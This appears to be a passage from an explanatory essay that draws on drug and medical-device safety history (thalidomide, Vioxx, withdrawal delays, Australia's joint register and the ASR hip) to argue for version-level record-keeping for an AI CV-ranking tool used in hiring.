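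This figure is the share of medicines with a problem that was found late. Nobody can calculate what share of all problems are found late, because trials stop many dangerous drugs from reaching the market and some harms remain undiscovered. The result doesn't show that the trials were poor, since most of the medicines stayed on sale with better warnings.

Safety events were more common among medicines that had received accelerated approval, which requires less evidence at the start. This suggests that easier approval leads to more harm after release, although these medicines also treat unusually serious illnesses, and patients may benefit from getting them early.

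How quickly people discovered a problem depended partly on how recognisable it was. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused limb defects so rare and distinctive that individual doctors recognised the pattern. By the time the manufacturer withdrew it there in November 1961, it had harmed thousands of children.

The painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many people the patients' age have these anyway, so no doctor could tell which ones the drug had caused. The decisive evidence came from a trial of 2,586 people testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel growths. Forty-six people taking the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 taking a placebo, and the difference appeared only after 18 months. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in September 2004.

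A wrongful rejection by the CV-ranking tool looks like any other rejection, so it is hard to trace to the tool, just as a heart attack is harder to trace to a particular cause than a rare birth defect is.

Even after a problem is found, the response can be slow. *Post-marketing Withdrawal of 462 Medicinal Products Because of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal was six years, and this delay did not consistently get shorter over time. Only 43 of the medicines were withdrawn worldwide.

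Registers of medical devices can speed up the detection of harm. Australia's national register of joint replacements records which model each patient received and whether surgeons later had to replace it, so it can calculate each model's failure rate and compare it with those of other models. By 2007 the register had identified an unusually high failure rate for a metal hip called the ASR, but it could not order a recall. The manufacturer, DePuy, stopped selling the hip in Australia in 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000.

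Correction after release worked best when someone recorded which product each person received, compared the results with those of an alternative, and could remove the product from the market. It also helped if users had another option, as surgeons did when they chose a hip implant for their next patient.

Software is easier to correct than drugs or implants, because the provider can fix the CV-ranking tool for all 200 employers overnight. But an overnight update can also cause harm, so a useful register for AI systems would have to record which version ranked each applicant. It would also have to keep that record for much longer than the six-month minimum the Act sets for employers' logs.
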